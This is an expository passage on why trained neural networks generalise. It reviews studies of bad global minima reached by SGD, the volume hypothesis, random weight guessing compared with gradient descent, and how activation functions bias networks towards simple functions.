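Training on the original images with the correct labels then started from the resulting weights. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. Training accuracy was essentially 100% in every row.

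| Training method | Random start | Prepared start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With randomly cropped and flipped images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain SGD, the prepared start lowered test accuracy by almost 29 percentage points. The pattern was similar for four kinds of network on four image datasets, and the largest drop was about 40 points, on CIFAR-100. Both starts led to global minima of the same training loss.

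Plain SGD moved only a short way from the prepared start, 0.21 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. Liu and colleagues interpret this as SGD making only the changes needed to fit the correct labels. With all three additions, the distance was 12.4 times the length of the final weight vector. By the triangle inequality, the prepared weight vector was at least 11 times as long as the final one, so much of the movement was shrinkage, as one would expect from a penalty on large weights.

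This experiment shows that bad global minima exist and that plain SGD doesn't always avoid them, but not that an ordinary random start is likely to lead to one. Plain SGD from random starts gave test accuracies that varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, which suggests that such starts seldom lead to bad minima. The open question is why random starts are so reliable.

### Solutions that take up more of weight space

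One answer is that most of the weight settings that fit the training data give good solutions. A function's volume is the share of these settings that compute it, when the weights are drawn from the distribution used for the random start. If SGD reaches functions roughly in proportion to their volume, the architecture and the starting distribution mostly determine which function training finds, and the path SGD takes matters less. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported early evidence for this from networks that learn functions of binary inputs.

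Mingard and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. They trained it from a million random starts, stopped each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly, and counted how often each combination of predictions on the 100 test images appeared.

Randomly drawn weights would almost never fit 10,000 images, so the volumes had to be estimated indirectly. The functions that very wide networks with random weights compute follow a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that a computer can condition on data directly. The estimate used a million samples from this process.

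The two samples agreed closely. They had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with several optimisers, and on pictures of clothing and film reviews. The agreement also held when they trained with one optimiser for 64 more passes after the network had fitted the data.

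The match is less surprising than the number of shared functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so the probability of a whole set of predictions is roughly a product of 100 separate probabilities. Much of the agreement may therefore arise because SGD and the Gaussian process are likely to misclassify the same images. The Gaussian process also describes infinitely wide networks, not the finite ones used in practice. In the experiments with squared error, the Gaussian process had to produce outputs close to 1 or −1 on the training images, which is stricter than requiring the correct class.

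Volume could explain why trained networks predict well, as well as which function training finds. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises the argument. Suppose that one random network in a million computes the target. Then someone who guesses weights until a network fits the data needs about a million guesses, so a wrong function has only about a million chances to fit by luck. A few hundred examples make that unlikely for any function with an error above 5%. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of guesses and doesn't depend on the number of weights.

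This works only if the target has a large volume. Pakman and colleagues point out that the training data alone cannot determine which solutions predict well, because that depends on the target. They argue that random networks' preference for simple functions is the more basic fact. Good solutions then have large volumes when the target is simple.

### Guessing weights instead of training

Chiang and colleagues, who named the volume hypothesis in 2022, tested it directly by guessing weights at random until a network fitted a handful of training images. The networks found this way classified new images about as well as networks trained by SGD.

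Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, trace this result to poor initialization for SGD. Chiang's team had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and SGD barely changes the weights any further.

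Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and 2,000 networks for each method. With large starting weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guessing. With the standard scale for starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing did not improve, because rescaling the layers of their ReLU networks leaves every classification the same.

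They also started SGD at networks found by guessing, which already classified every training image correctly. Test accuracy rose in almost every case. SGD keeps changing a network after it fits every training image because the loss falls further as the margin between classes widens. When trained with SGD, wider networks had larger margins and made better predictions, while guessing gained almost nothing from width. Extra depth helped neither method and made guessing worse.

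These experiments used at most 32 training images, because guessing soon takes too many attempts. The chance that a random labelling is correct on every image is 1 in 65,536 for 16 images and 1 in 4.3 billion for 32.

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used larger training sets and reached the opposite conclusion. They adapted a method from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. On four tasks, the most common solutions at low training loss matched or beat the test performance of those SGD found. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded at a width of 1,000.

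### Does more data settle the dispute?

Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained the disagreement, so they measured volumes at three sizes. They restricted every weight to 1 or −1, so a volume is a count of weight settings. Their smallest network had about 76,000 weights.

Since nobody can check 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ settings, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It is more likely to make moves towards combinations it currently estimates to be rare, and at each step it raises the estimate for the current combination. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The longest run took 645 hours.

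For the smallest network, the table compares the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images with the average accuracy after gradient training.

| Training images | MNIST, random weights | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random weights | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
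| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the amount of data grows, which would reconcile the earlier results. They compared 12 combinations of three networks, two data sets and two training methods. The gap narrowed in all 12 between 30 and 300 images, but between 300 and 600 images it narrowed in eight and widened in four. At 600 images, gradient training was still ahead in all 12, by 5 to 14 percentage points.

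Whether the advantage of gradient descent shrinks with more training images also depends on how one measures it. The gap in percentage points narrowed on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST between 30 and 600 images. But on MNIST, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

Besides training set size, the disagreement may come from how the studies define fitting the data. Peleg and Hein, like Pakman and colleagues, counted every network that gives the correct labels, including those that barely separate the classes. Yang and colleagues measured volume at low training loss, which for classification favours networks with clear margins. This stricter definition could by itself raise the quality of a typical solution.

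The solutions that gradient training finds are not always better than random ones. In *grokking*, a network fits its training data long before it predicts new data well. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that, in these cases, gradient-based optimisers can trap a network in solutions that predict poorly, and solutions with large volume have an especially big advantage. The paper compares this trapping to a liquid that cools too quickly and freezes into a disordered glass.

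### A case where width and depth have opposite effects

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove what guessing does on a simpler problem, recovering a matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. The matrix has low rank, meaning all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. The learner represents it as a product of random matrices, with an optional activation function between them.

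As the inner matrices get wider, guessing provably becomes no better than drawing the weights once and ignoring the data. The proof covers activation functions with ρ(−z) = −ρ(z), such as tanh and the sine, but not the ReLU. Earlier work proves that gradient descent from small starting weights can recover the matrix, so the path gradient descent takes does matter here. However, for products without an activation function and with a fixed overall size, guessing provably becomes perfect as the number of matrices grows.

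For example, suppose the first row of a two-by-two matrix is 0.2 and 0.4, and the second row starts with 0.4. If the rows are multiples of one another, the missing entry must be 0.8. In a product of two very wide random matrices, the four entries are almost independent, so knowing three of them gives almost no information about the fourth. A product of many random matrices nearly always has one dominant pattern, which makes its rows almost multiples of one another. If such a product matches the three known entries, its fourth must be close to 0.8.

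Volume therefore favours the right answer when the architecture makes matrices like the target common. Whether it does depends on the shape of the network, and there is no general rule that either volume or the optimization path always determines which solution training finds.

### What the activation function favours

The activation function also influences which functions are common in weight space. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues examined untrained networks with random weights. They found that most weight settings give functions of a characteristic complexity, which is low for ReLU networks. Other activation functions can make the typical function more complex, so a bias towards simple functions is not a general property of neural networks.

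A ReLU neuron with a single input has one fold, and multiplying its weight and bias by 10 makes its slope steeper without moving the fold. But a neuron that computes sin(wx + b) oscillates faster as w grows. If w is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and b is uniform over a full period, the neuron's output crosses zero about 0.5 times on average for x between −1 and 1. With standard deviation 10, it crosses about five times.

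The scale of the starting weights affects deep ReLU networks somewhat, because larger weights change the relative importance of the biases in different layers. But when Hanin and Rolnick varied this scale in their memorisation test, the number of regions hardly changed. With a sine or tanh, choosing the scale also means choosing how complex the starting function is.

Pakman and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Mingard and co-authors that links this preference for simple functions to accuracy on new data. In random networks, the probability of a function can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. Moving the networks into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, weakens the preference and reduces that accuracy.

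A preference for simple functions is a disadvantage when the target is complicated. It also applies only to the random start, and training can add other preferences, as early alignment does when the starting weights are very small.
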